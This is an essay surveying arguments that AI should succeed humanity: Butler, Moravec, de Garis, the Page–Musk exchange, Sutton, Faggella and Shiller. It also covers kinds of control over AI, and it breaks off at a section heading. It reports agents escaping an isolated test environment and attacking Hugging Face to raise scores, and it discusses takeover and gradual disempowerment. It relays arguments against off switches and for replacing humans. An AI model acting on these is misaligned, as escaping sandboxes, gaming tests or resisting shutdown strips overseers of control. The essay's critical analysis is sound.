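# AI as the next stage of evolution, and whether anyone should control it

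## Where the idea comes from and what control means

Some researchers, investors and writers regard artificial intelligence (AI) as the next stage of evolution, a kind of mind that will follow human beings and perhaps replace them. Others want people to keep AI under their direction but disagree about which people. The dispute is about who, if anyone, should direct machines if they come to do nearly all intellectual work better than the best human experts, including scientific research, military planning and the design of further machines. The possibilities include one government, a handful of companies, the public, many separate owners, or the machines themselves.

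Researchers call AI of this kind superintelligence. Rafizadeh, in *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?*, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition: an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". Because the definition covers only performance, it leaves open whether such a system would be conscious or have aims of its own. Much of the argument about succession depends on those two questions.

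### From Butler to de Garis

Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Its central idea is natural selection, in which inherited traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common over generations without anyone planning the result. Four years later the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, applied the theory to machines in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*.

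Butler traced machines from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day, and observed that they had developed far faster than plants or animals ever did. He suggested that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for living things. People keep and copy the designs that serve them and let the others die out, as watches might one day replace clocks. People also keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and Butler thought this power would become to machines what intellect has been to humanity. He concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He expected people to become the machines' domestic animals and to be treated well, since machines would still need people to build and repair them. He called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun.

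Butler is partly joking, as when he imagines people longing for a fertile union between two steam engines. But his letter raises a problem that later writers inherited. If people select machines by using them, they are in the position of breeders, who ordinarily have control. Butler replied that more and more people were spending their lives tending machines, so it had become unclear who was keeping whom. *Darwin Among the Machines*, a later article with the same title as the letter, notes that he developed these ideas further in his novel *Erewhon*.

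In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good described a much quicker mechanism. A machine better than people at designing machines could design a better one still, and repeating this would produce an "intelligence explosion". *Is This the Singularity?* recounts that Good thought such a machine would be the last invention people ever had to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge predicted that people would be able to build superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and thought it would end "the human era".

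In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec was far more cheerful than Butler about where evolution was leading. In the passages collected by organism.earth, he argues that humans pass on both genes and culture, which they store in brains, libraries and computers. Culture changes faster than genes, and printing sped it up further, but so far it has needed human bodies to carry it. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can go on without those bodies, and human DNA will have lost the race to a new competitor. Moravec called the resulting world "postbiological". Because he saw the machines as humanity's "artificial progeny", he could write of the human race being swept away and deny that this was oblivion. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review of the book, Leithauser took Moravec to be redrawing the tree of life so that its deepest division was between organic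 and inorganic life.

Moravec ended by arguing that people had acquired some foresight, which evolution lacks, and could use it to guide what came next. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, recalled that *Mind Children* had forecast humanlike performance from a ten-thousand-dollar personal computer in forty years, or about 2028.

Hugo de Garis, who built artificial brains for a living, expected people to fight over whether to build ultra-intelligent machines. In 1989 he was already writing about the moral dilemmas of such machines in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), an essay published the next year. An "artilect" is an artificial intellect. His names for the two sides were in use by August 1997, when *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997) described the Cosmists, who favour building the machines, and the Terrans, who oppose it. De Garis's *The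 Artilect War*, the fullest short statement of the dispute, came about a decade later. It adds a third group, the Cyborgs, who hope to become artilects by adding components to their own brains.

His Cosmists make two sorts of argument. The first is about value. It holds that human concerns look small beside a universe of a trillion trillion stars, and that building a higher form of being is the next step up the evolutionary ladder. The second is that people will build such beings regardless, because curiosity, a huge robot industry and rival armies will all push them to. Someone could accept either sort without the other. Shapiro (2026) draws the same distinction in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, where he writes that machines being able to replace people does not mean they should or will.

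The Terrans reply that artilects might see people as pests, and that machines built by artificial evolution would be too complex to predict. They also complain that the Cosmists are risking the lives of people who never agreed to it. This last complaint is about legitimacy, which is the right, as opposed to the power, to make decisions that bind others.

De Garis supported the forecast with arithmetic. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons with 10^4 connections each, and each connection signals at up to 10 bits a second, which makes 10^16 bits a second. A handheld machine that stored one bit on every atom could process 10^40 bits a second, or 10^24 times as many. He expected storage at that density by about 2020, but it did not arrive. He also conceded that raw speed is not intelligence, and that engineers would first have to learn from neuroscience how brains think. His prediction of a war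 that would kill billions is even weaker, because it extends a curve through three earlier wars. At his talks, he asked audiences to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extermination, and they usually split somewhere between 60/40 and 40/60. People who attend a talk on artilects don't represent the public, but the votes show that the Cosmist position could attract ordinary listeners as well as de Garis, who was himself torn.

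### Page and Musk

The best-known exchange on the subject was between Elon Musk and Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, who both had the money to act on their views. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who was there, dates it in *Life 3.0* (2017) to 18 July 2015, at a party Musk and his then wife gave in California's Napa Valley. Page argued late into the night that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. He said that if people let digital minds be free rather than trying to stop or enslave them, the outcome would almost certainly be good. He also thought that life ought to spread through the galaxy, and that it could only do so in digital form. In contrast to Musk, he worried that fear of AI would delay all this, or that the military would take AI over.

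Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life would not destroy everything people care about. Page sometimes called him a "specieist", someone who treats a life form as inferior because it is made of silicon. Tegmark calls Page's position digital utopianism and lists the AI researcher Richard Sutton among its other supporters.

Accounts differ on the date and, more seriously, on what Page said. Walter Isaacson's *The control key* (2023) places a passionate debate between Musk and Page at Musk's birthday party in 2013, also in Napa Valley. Business Insider (2023), relying on *The New York Times*, places the insult at Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015, which agrees with Tegmark. Musk and Page had argued about AI for years, so Isaacson may be describing a different evening.

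Musk gave his version under oath in April 2026, in a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding mission as a nonprofit. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he told the jury OpenAI exists because Page called him a specieist. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes him as saying that he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said that would be fine so long as AI survived. Tegmark's account includes nothing that extreme. Tegmark was a bystander who published his account about two years after the exchange, while Musk spoke almost eleven years after it, as a litigant with a stake in the story. On the evidence, Page thought digital life would be good and that favouring humans over it was a prejudice. The evidence that he also accepted human extinction is Musk's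 testimony.

### Successionism and its neighbours

According to Business Insider, Page also said that humans would eventually merge with machines. Merging is different from being replaced, and the views based on each idea have different names.

Successionism is the view that AI should take over from humanity as the leading form of intelligence, even at the cost of human interests or survival. The journalist Sigal Samuel, whom Torres (2026) quotes in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, adds that successionists think even aligning AI with human values is wrong, since AI could become our moral superior. Daniel Faggella, who wants people to build a "worthy successor", is a current example. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a critical essay, uses a broader definition that includes ideologies that present replacement as inevitable. But a person can expect the takeover, and even dread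 it, without believing it should happen.

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, such as by living far longer or moving their minds onto computers. De Garis's Cyborgs are transhumanists. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, regards such hopes as the alchemists' old dream under a new name. Torres objects more harshly that enhanced "posthumans" would find ordinary people useless and in the way, so transhumanism too would end in the extinction of our species. This prediction about how posthumans would behave may prove right, but many transhumanists say they want both kinds of people to live side by side.

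Accelerationism is the view that people should speed up technological and market change and not steer it. The philosopher Nick Land is an early source, and the current form is called effective accelerationism, or e/acc. An accelerationist need not want humanity to be replaced, though *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes a headline saying that effective accelerationists do not care whether it is.

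Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct fit what people intend or value. People often confuse it with control. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Musk, in his testimony, compared advanced AI to a very smart child. You cannot control the child once it grows up, he said, but you can instil values such as honesty. An aligned system might likewise do what people value even though nobody could stop it, while a perfectly controlled system could have an owner who wants something terrible.

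### Three senses of control

The word "control" itself covers at least three things in these debates.

Control over development is the power to decide whether anyone builds a given kind of AI, how fast, and under what conditions. Governments can exercise it through bans or licences, and companies exercise it whenever they decide what to train. De Garis's Terrans wanted this kind of control.

Control over a running system means being able to see what it is doing, correct it, restrict it and switch it off. I. J. Good had this in mind when he hoped for a docile machine.

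Control over the direction of society is the power to decide what goals laws, economies and institutions serve. Marshall (2026) discusses this kind of control in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, where he writes that key decisions across global society could pass from humans to machines. A handover is a deliberate transfer of this control from people to AI systems.

People can have one of these kinds of control and lack another. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described two ways of losing control in an interview for NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*. On the fast route, powerful machines decide that people are a threat and act against them, so people first lose control of running systems. On the slow route, an office worker teaches an AI system to do the job, and the same thing happens in companies, universities and governments. As people do less of the thinking, their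 abilities waste away and they depend on the machines more. Every system could obey its operator and have a working off switch, and people would still have lost their say over where society goes. Writers on AI call this gradual disempowerment, meaning that people lose influence without a sudden takeover because institutions come to need them less.

People can also control development without having the other kinds of control. A government might completely prevent a certain kind of training at home but have no power over a system running abroad. Or a society might decide, after long debate, to build a superintelligence and hand authority to it. People would then have used their control over development to give up control over everything that followed.

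### Who might hold it

For each of these senses there are six possible holders.

| Holder | What the arrangement looks like | What it takes to stop a system |
|---|---|---|
| One party | A single government, company or international body decides | That party's decision |
| A few | Several states or companies each run powerful systems | Each can stop its own; stopping a rival's takes a bargain or force |
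| Many, separately (decentralised control) | Many parties each hold some AI capability and none can direct the rest | Each owner can stop only its own system |
| Many, jointly (joint control) | Several parties must agree before anyone builds or uses a powerful system | Enough refusals to prevent agreement |
| The AI itself | AI systems have authority, whether people gave it or the systems took it | The systems' own choice |
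| No one | Competition produces outcomes that nobody chose | Nobody is in a position to do it |

Who controls AI can depend on what "control" means. A few companies might decide which models get built, while millions of people run their own copies and nobody directs the effect on society.

The two rows for "many" are easy to confuse because people describe both as sharing control. If a company publishes a model for anyone to download, each user controls a copy and can switch it off, but nobody, including the company, can recall the model or stop all use of it. If the company instead encrypts the model and divides the key among five parties, so that the model runs only when three of them agree, no party can use it alone and any three can block it by refusing.

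In general, if *n* parties hold the key and *k* of them must agree, blocking the model takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals. Setting *k* equal to *n* gives every party a veto. For the downloadable model, *k* is 1, so any holder can run it alone, and stopping it takes a refusal from every holder, whose number grows with each download. Many people therefore control copies of that model, but no one controls whether it stays in use. With the divided key, the group as a whole does have that control. The arrangement is fragile, though, because if one party copies the model while it is unlocked and publishes the copy, the group loses joint control and the model becomes downloadable, as in the first case.

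### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI used thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at its rival Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, worked out with the company's model Claude. AI also does much of the work of building AI. *Is This the Singularity?* reports that Anthropic's models wrote 80% of the company's new code in May. It also reports that hundreds of agents had escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get better test scores. Soon after Alpöge's announcement Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that what people do over the next year will matter greatly. Common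 Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* quotes him rejecting a handover of society to AI. Others in the industry expect such a handover, and some would welcome it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that many people she met in San Francisco think giving control to a benevolent AI is one of the better outcomes available. A developer at a large AI lab told her he could see no other option once superintelligence exists.

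## The case that AI should succeed humanity

Successionists think a future run by AI could be better than a human one even if people were worse off or went extinct. The people Teslo met in San Francisco who expect a benevolent AI to rule still judge that prospect by what it would do for humans. Scott Alexander, who finds a handover plausible because of how it could benefit humans, objects in *Against Against Handover* to critics who treat the two views as the same.

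The best-known image of AI succession comes from Elon Musk, who presented it as something to fear. In 2014 he wrote on Twitter that he hoped humanity was not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, though he thought this increasingly probable. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system and then has nothing left to do. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) rejects letting AI take the lead as an abdication of responsibility, but acknowledges the temptation: people have made a world with plenty for some and suffering for many, and AI may turn out cleverer. Richard Sutton, the most eminent advocate of succession, thinks people should be proud of it.

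### Sutton's argument

Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest award in computer science. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* he said that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable", and gave four premises for it:

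1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton had made the same four claims in a keynote in Shanghai in September 2025, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). Patel accepted all four. But they are only forecasts, and Sutton told Patel that succession might turn out well or badly.

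Sutton's reasons for welcoming it are separate. One is that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building intelligence would mean they had succeeded. For the other, he asks listeners to stop thinking as humans and take "the point of view of the universe". He divides the history of the universe into four stages, in which dust gathers into stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life now gives rise to designed entities. Plants, animals and people are all replicators, able to copy themselves without understanding how the copies work. Parents, for example, can produce an intelligent child while knowing almost nothing about intelligence. The makers of a designed mind understand it, so they can change it in different ways and at different speeds, and it can go on to design others. Sutton thinks replication might eventually stop. In the abstract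 of his lecture *The future of AI*, he calls AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and recommends courage, pride and a sense of adventure.

The contrast between replication and design fits bridges and aeroplanes better than it fits existing AI. Developers train today's systems on enormous amounts of data, can copy them perfectly in minutes, and only partly understand how they work. By Sutton's own definition, such systems are closer to replicated things than to designed ones. He could answer that he regards current language models as a dead end and has later systems in mind. But then the transition he wants people to be proud of has not happened yet, and whether it happens depends on people understanding AI before they hand anything over to it.

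Sutton said that people can regard AIs as their offspring and celebrate what they achieve, or regard them as strangers and be horrified. "It's our choice," he said, though he admitted that it is odd to call something a choice when people feel so strongly about it.

### Whether kinship is enough

Patel replied that calling AIs family would not settle much. The Nazis were human, but anyone who learned that the next generation would be Nazis would worry about handing them power. So a person could accept AIs as part of humanity and still object to their gaining great power very quickly while nobody fully understands them.

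Sutton said that most people already have no influence over who controls nuclear weapons or governments, so they would lose less than they suppose. Another interview with him, Faggella's *Richard Sutton*, is subtitled "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place". Sutton added that people's feelings about change depend on how they rate the present, which he rates as "pretty bad". Patel pointed out that the Russian Revolution was also a change, and that a Russian unhappy with the tsar would have been wise to ask what would replace him. Sutton then warned against feeling entitled, as if humans should always have things their way because they were here first. He thinks people who try to steer the whole future will disagree and fight about it, and would do better to work on goals closer to their own lives.

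None of this answers the objection. If most people have little say over nuclear weapons, that could equally be a reason to give them more say. Patel then suggested that people could raise AIs as good parents raise children, teaching them values such as honesty and a refusal to do harm without planning their careers. Sutton asked whether any values are universal, but he accepted the idea of teaching general principles and added the principle that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people". The two men's views were closer at the end of the exchange than at the start.

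That condition is hard to reconcile with his other statements, because a change that people may not resist is not voluntary in any ordinary sense. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that people should not resist the succession.

Sutton also uses the comparison with children to argue against control over running systems. According to a *Wall Street Journal* essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he replied that he did not think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". Parents would refuse the button, but societies restrain other people's grown children through courts and police, and people don't generally see this as a lack of love. Yoshua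 Bengio, whose work helped found modern AI, wants the law to intervene much earlier. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he said that Sutton and Larry Page want to play dice with humanity's future, and that it should be a crime to try to build AI systems that could overpower people and have their own self-interest by design.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a more careful version of the kinship argument. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* he says that AIs are people's descendants in the literal sense used by the general theory of selection, in which a descendant is any later thing that resembles an earlier thing because the earlier one caused it. Genes and culture can both produce such resemblance, and AIs are inheriting nearly all the human culture they can. Evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals who live alongside them and indulgent towards descendants, even very different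 ones, and Hanson thinks AIs belong in the second group.

Hanson's definition of a descendant is broad enough to include a novel, and even a kicked pebble that knocks other pebbles along, so he needs criteria for which descendants deserve indulgence. He chooses those that inherit the most features, most need support, do the least harm to other descendants, and are most likely to spread widely in many circumstances. An AI lineage that ended the human lineage would do badly on the harm criterion, because future humans are descendants too. Hanson's criteria therefore favour AIs that live alongside people over AIs that replace them.

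### What would make a successor worthy

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research company, agrees with Sutton that humanity should not expect to stay in charge for ever. Unlike Sutton, he thinks most possible successors would be a disaster. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, he believes the goal of AI development should be a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would prefer it to determine the future. In his interview series, which includes *Joscha Bach*, he asks guests which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future".

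Faggella wants the successor to have two traits above all. It must be conscious, because a universe without experience would contain nothing good or bad. It must also be autopoietic, a term from biology for a system that produces and maintains itself. Faggella extends the term to cover the power to keep developing new abilities and new kinds of experience, and he calls the full range of such powers "potentia". A machine that killed everyone and then spent eternity on some pointless task would have neither trait, and he would consider it a catastrophe for such a machine to replace humanity.

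*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) sets Faggella apart from more extreme successionists because he explicitly opposes human torment and destruction, but it adds that his position still leaves humanity open to being replaced. Koetsier's *After AGI with Dan Faggella* describes how Faggella sorts people's views by goal (preservation, progression or ascension) and by method (control, collaboration or openness). Someone can therefore want ascension to a posthuman future and also want tight control over how people get there.

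This test is hard to apply. There is no agreed way to tell whether a machine is conscious, and potentia is vague. That vagueness may help Faggella's case. When people name a single measurable quantity as the source of all value, its maximum usually turns out to be absurd. On one standard mathematical definition of complexity, for example, the most complex thing possible is random noise. Faggella avoids this problem because nobody can measure potentia, but for the same reason nobody can check whether a given AI has enough of it.

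### The symposium in New York

In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the worthy successor at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel attended for her Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), on condition that she name only the keynote speakers. Attendees included employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that help shape the American government's AI policy.

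Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He described it as a flame and humanity as the torch that carries it now. If AI could carry the flame much further and produce forms of bliss and moral value that people cannot imagine, he asked, why should people stand in its way? The audience applauded loudly. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued that AI could remain "just a tool for us", Faggella replied that Carson was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

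Over drinks afterwards, the guests also disagreed with one another. Some were transhumanists who hoped to keep a version of humanity going. A biologist wanted AI to work out how best to merge with people and then control both its own evolution and theirs. The biologist expected only a select group to make the transition. A researcher at a large AI company said it would be all right if no humans survived, because AIs have learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them.

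At an earlier gathering of Faggella's, in San Francisco that June, the writer Ginevra Davis argued that human values might be impossible to translate into machines. She proposed "cosmic alignment", meaning AI that looks for undiscovered universal values. Samuel denies that such values exist, writing that value is always value *to someone*, "and we're valuable to us".

Vox concludes that successionism is no longer a fringe view. The guest list is weak evidence for that, since people go to such events out of curiosity, and Carson went in order to disagree. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism, gives a more plausible estimate. He says there are few believers but that they hold very influential positions.

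### Shiller's argument for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller set out the most rigorous version of the case in 2017, in the journal *Bioethics*. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* does without stages of the universe and asks only what people owe to future generations. The argument runs as follows:

1. People will be able to build artificial minds that match natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, the capacity for joy, and the ability to love.
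2. It will be comparatively easy to build them without human failings. Evolution selected for survival and not for well-being, which is why people age, want things they cannot have, and are cruel to one another. Designers need not pass any of this on.
3. When people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.
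4. Human lives are well short of the best possible, and well-designed artificial creatures could come much closer.
5. Land, energy and materials are limited, and would support more well-being if people spent them on artificial creatures.

He concludes that once such creatures are possible, humanity should engineer its own extinction to make room for them.

Shiller devotes most of his philosophical argument to defending the Future Beneficence Principle. He starts from a weaker principle that few people reject, which is that the present generation should not make itself slightly richer by making future generations much worse off, for example by burning coal without limit. But a different energy policy would lead different couples to meet and have different children. The people who suffer from the coal would not otherwise have existed, so it is hard to say that the policy made them worse off.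 If the policy is still wrong, the reason must be that it produces a lower level of well-being than people could have produced. Shiller argues that someone who must not choose the lower level when a higher one is available also has reason to choose the higher one. He adds that nearly every large policy does some harm in the far future, so a morality that counted only harms would forbid nearly everything.

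Shiller considers three objections. The first is that imperfection gives human life its depth. He answers that designers could include imperfections, and that evolution is unlikely to have produced exactly the right amount of misery. The second is that medicine could perfect people. He answers that building a new creature is probably easier than repairing an old one, and that human bodies would still need a lot of food and space. The third is that humanity should be kept for the sake of diversity. He answers that artificial creatures could vary much more than people do, and that a small number of humans could be kept in any case. That last concession means his argument supports drastically reducing the human population but is neutral about eliminating it entirely.

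Shiller presents the paper partly as a challenge, asking readers who reject his conclusion to identify the premise they reject. His claim that human vices will be easy to leave out looks weaker than it did in 2017. He pictured engineers choosing a mind's character as they might choose its memory, but developers train AI systems and then find out how they behave. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face to raise their test scores, though nobody had specified that they should cheat. Such vices may prove curable, but they are not limited to evolved creatures. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, holds that the only morally compelling reason to become posthuman would be that posthumanity is a better state than present humanity, and he questions the argument that it would be.

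*Eigenism* (2026) challenges the premise about resources by rejecting utilitarian arithmetic in which twice as many contented minds always have twice the value. It argues that anyone who reasons this way will trade human civilisation for a vast, barely happy population of AIs. It proposes that individuals matter most when they bring something irreplaceable to a community, so making many more copies of a mind adds little. This objection is stronger against the crude version of the replacement argument than against Shiller, who wants artificial lives to be much better and more varied than human ones. But the idea that value depends on connections between individuals still applies to him, because replacing humanity would destroy existing connections even if a successor population had rich ones of its own.

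Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, reject the comparison of totals, arguing that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings and should be preserved. They would consider a successor only if something else, such as climate change or an incurable virus, were driving humanity towards extinction, and the successor would then have to preserve and hand down what humans had valued. Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* gives a reason to build such beings that does not depend on replacing anyone. He argues that people's lives gain meaning when they can expect human-like lives to continue after they die, and that artificial offspring could help provide this.

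### Killing and not having children

Shiller claims only that replacement would be "the good and decent thing" for the species to do. He says he is not defending force or suicide. Humanity could end as successive generations had artificial children instead of natural ones, or as its numbers gradually declined. The last humans would have one another and their artificial children for company. He leaves open whether anyone has a duty to take part, and says that a right to reproductive autonomy may entitle people to have natural children.

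Shiller's prohibition on force does not follow from his argument, however. The Future Beneficence Principle requires only sacrifices that are small compared with the benefits they bring. Shiller notes that a perpetual utopia would produce benefits forever, and that this strengthens the reason to create it. Even the violent death of everyone now alive would be a small sacrifice compared with unlimited benefits. A reader who accepts the principle and has no independent belief in rights could therefore accept the use of force, which Shiller rejects. He can avoid this conclusion by treating rights as limits on what anyone may do to produce a better overall outcome, and his remarks on force and reproductive autonomy suggest that he does.

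If participation is voluntary, humanity cannot simply decide to go extinct. A few thousand people who keep having children are enough to sustain the species, and some people would certainly do so. A peaceful, voluntary programme would therefore produce a smaller humanity living among many artificial beings. Somebody would have to overrule the people who declined before there could be a world without humans.

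### Prejudice or loyalty

The moral dispute centres on Page's complaint that Musk was a "specieist", and Shiller ends with the same concern. He warns that people's attachment to their own existence leads to well-known biases in favour of their own sex, race or species. A racist gives less weight to someone's pain because of a feature that has nothing to do with how much it hurts. If a silicon mind could suffer as a person does, ignoring its suffering because it is made of silicon would be the same mistake.

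That is a good argument that conscious AIs would deserve moral concern, but successionists need more. It does not show that AIs should be in charge, or that anyone has to create them. In *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024), a series of essays, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that people who worry about AI taking over are mostly worried about what it would value, and many of them would be content with digital minds that cared about good things. Someone who fears an AI that wants only to make paperclips objects to that goal, not to the AI being a machine. Carlsmith also tells the story of Timothy Treadwell, who lived gently among Alaska's grizzly bears for many summers until one of them killed and ate him. AIs may likewise deserve gentle treatment and still harm the people who treat them gently.

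Some critics go further and defend a preference for humans as such. Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, compares it to loyalty to one's family. Parents who feed their own child first do not believe that their child is objectively worth more than the child next door. If they learned that the neighbours' children were happier, cleverer and kinder, they would still have no reason to give up having children in the neighbours' favour. Samuel's remark that humans are valuable to themselves is similar, since it does not depend on an objective ranking of species.

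A racist could make the same argument about a race, so the defence works only if loyalty has limits, as it does in families. Parents may spend their money on their own child, but they may not steal from another child or hurt one. Racism breaks that rule because it denies existing people what they are owed, but refusing to build a successor does not, because beings who are never created cannot be wronged. Shiller would answer that the coal example shows people can act wrongly without wronging anyone in particular. But in that example, the present generation would give up some wealth so that a future generation of people could live better lives. Under his own proposal, it would give up human successors altogether, which is a much larger sacrifice.

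Loyalty to humanity justifies less once conscious AIs exist. It would not entitle people to torment such AIs or delete them for convenience, and AIs might have loyalties of their own. Each group would then have good reason to put itself first, and appealing to loyalty would not settle which should give way. The loyalty defence does establish that people who decline to be replaced are not bigots. Successionists who call it wrong to align AI with human values would need to show that it is wrong for humans to favour their own kind, and the comparison with racism does not show this.

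### A successor that feels nothing

The arguments so far assume that there would be someone to benefit. If AIs have no conscious experience, then by Shiller's and Faggella's standards, replacing humanity with even a galaxy full of them would be a total loss. The cosmologist Martin Rees accepts the same condition, judging from the subtitle of Faggella's *Martin Rees*, "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". Sutton's case to Patel is more vulnerable to this objection, because he talks about design, intelligence and power but doesn't say whether the designed beings would feel anything.

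Experts disagree about whether machines can be conscious. Shiller argues that they can, since artificial versions of neurons already reproduce some of what neurons do. If neurons control all human action, a machine with the right artificial neurons would act just as people do, which would be a strong reason to think it has experiences too. He makes this argument only in a footnote, and calls it "very reasonable" to hold that people could never know whether a machine is conscious.

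The neuroscientist Anil Seth is a leading sceptic of AI consciousness. *What the Bio-Essentialists Get Wrong*, an essay hostile to his view, summarises his reasoning. Seth argues that software can be moved from one computer to another, but that what a brain does cannot be separated from its material in this way, because neurons do more than compute. They also keep themselves alive, regulate their own chemistry and generate electromagnetic fields. If consciousness depends on what brains do, and what they do depends on what they are made of, then silicon is not a candidate for consciousness. The essay replies that Seth has not shown that metabolism has anything to do with consciousness, and might be treating mere maintenance as essential. This is a fair criticism of Seth's confidence, but it gives no positive reason to think that AIs are conscious, and the burden of providing one falls on those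 who propose to replace humanity.

Suppose a future in which humans use all the available resources is worth 1, and one in which conscious AIs use them is worth *m*. Let *p* be the probability that the AIs are conscious, and count an unconscious future as worth nothing. Replacement then has the higher expected value whenever *p* × *m* is greater than 1. If the conscious AI future is twice as good as the human one, *p* must be above 50%, but if it is a million times as good, *p* only has to be above one in a million. Successionists often describe bliss beyond human imagination, which implies a very large *m*, and a large enough *m* outweighs almost any doubt about whether the AIs would be conscious.

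This arithmetic compares replacement only with a future that has no AIs in it. Humans could instead keep a share *s* of the resources and leave the rest to AIs, which would give an expected value of *s* + (1 − *s*) × *p* × *m*. Removing the humans as well would add only *s* × (*p* × *m* − 1), which is always less than a fraction *s* of the value of replacement. If humans kept a billionth of the galaxy's resources, removing them would add less than a billionth of that value, however blissful the AIs were. The calculation assumes that value rises in proportion to resources, as successionists tend to assume when they argue from efficiency. It also leaves out the benefit of waiting, since humans who keep their share can still change their minds if they learn more about consciousness, while extinction is irreversible.

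### New beings or transformed people

Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of Silicon Valley's beliefs about the future, thinks the argument over AI successionism hides a larger danger. Torres says our species could be replaced in two ways. AI successionists want to build new, autonomous beings, which would displace people as an invasive species displaces native animals. Many others in the industry reject this. As transhumanists, they want the posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves. Torres gives the example of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who is not an AI successionist but has said that people will have to merge with machines to survive, and who signed up to have his brain digitised after death.

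Torres says replacing humanity with posthumans of this kind would take two steps, first creating them and then letting them take over from everyone else. Some people want only the first step, which Torres calls the coexistence view and considers "totally implausible", because ordinary people would have no role left and would keep using finite resources that posthumans might think they could put to better use. Posthumans might even have moral reasons not to keep humans around. Torres cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, as having wondered aloud whether humans are "kind of too sad" to keep. Remarks at the New York symposium give some support to Torres's doubts about coexistence. The biologist who expected only a select group to make the transition did not, in Samuel's account, say what would happen to everyone else.

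Some replies from defenders of coexistence are better than others. Gregory Stock, a biophysicist, argues in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* (2026) that a superintelligence would not need to get rid of people because they are so useful to it. This might be true for a while, but only until machines could do the same work more cheaply, which superintelligent machines could do almost by definition.

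A better reply is that Torres assumes posthumans would keep only what is useful to them. People look after elderly parents and set aside land for wild animals without expecting a return. Posthumans who had once been human would have parents, friends and perhaps children who had stayed human. *Why They Disagree* (2025) maps out the reasoning of optimists, some of whom expect AI and biological life to coexist, with AI carrying life beyond Earth. If that happened, humans would need only a tiny share of the resources. But people's treatment of animals is at best a mixed precedent. They have protected some species and driven many others to extinction, usually without meaning to, because they wanted the land.

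Torres has shown that coexistence is fragile, but not that it is impossible. If ordinary people can rely only on the affection of far more powerful posthumans, their survival depends on that affection lasting as long as the posthumans do, through every change the posthumans make to themselves. A defender of coexistence would do better to ask for rights, property and a veto for ordinary people over the decisions that affect them. People could insist on having these before any posthumans exist, while they can still refuse.

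## Accelerationism and the case for leaving AI unsteered

Rights and vetoes for ordinary people are useful only if somebody can steer what comes next, and accelerationists doubt that anybody can. Nick Land thinks capitalism and technology are escaping human control, and he welcomes this. Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), is more hopeful and argues that people would gain enormously from AI if nobody tried to plan it.

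### Land's runaway process

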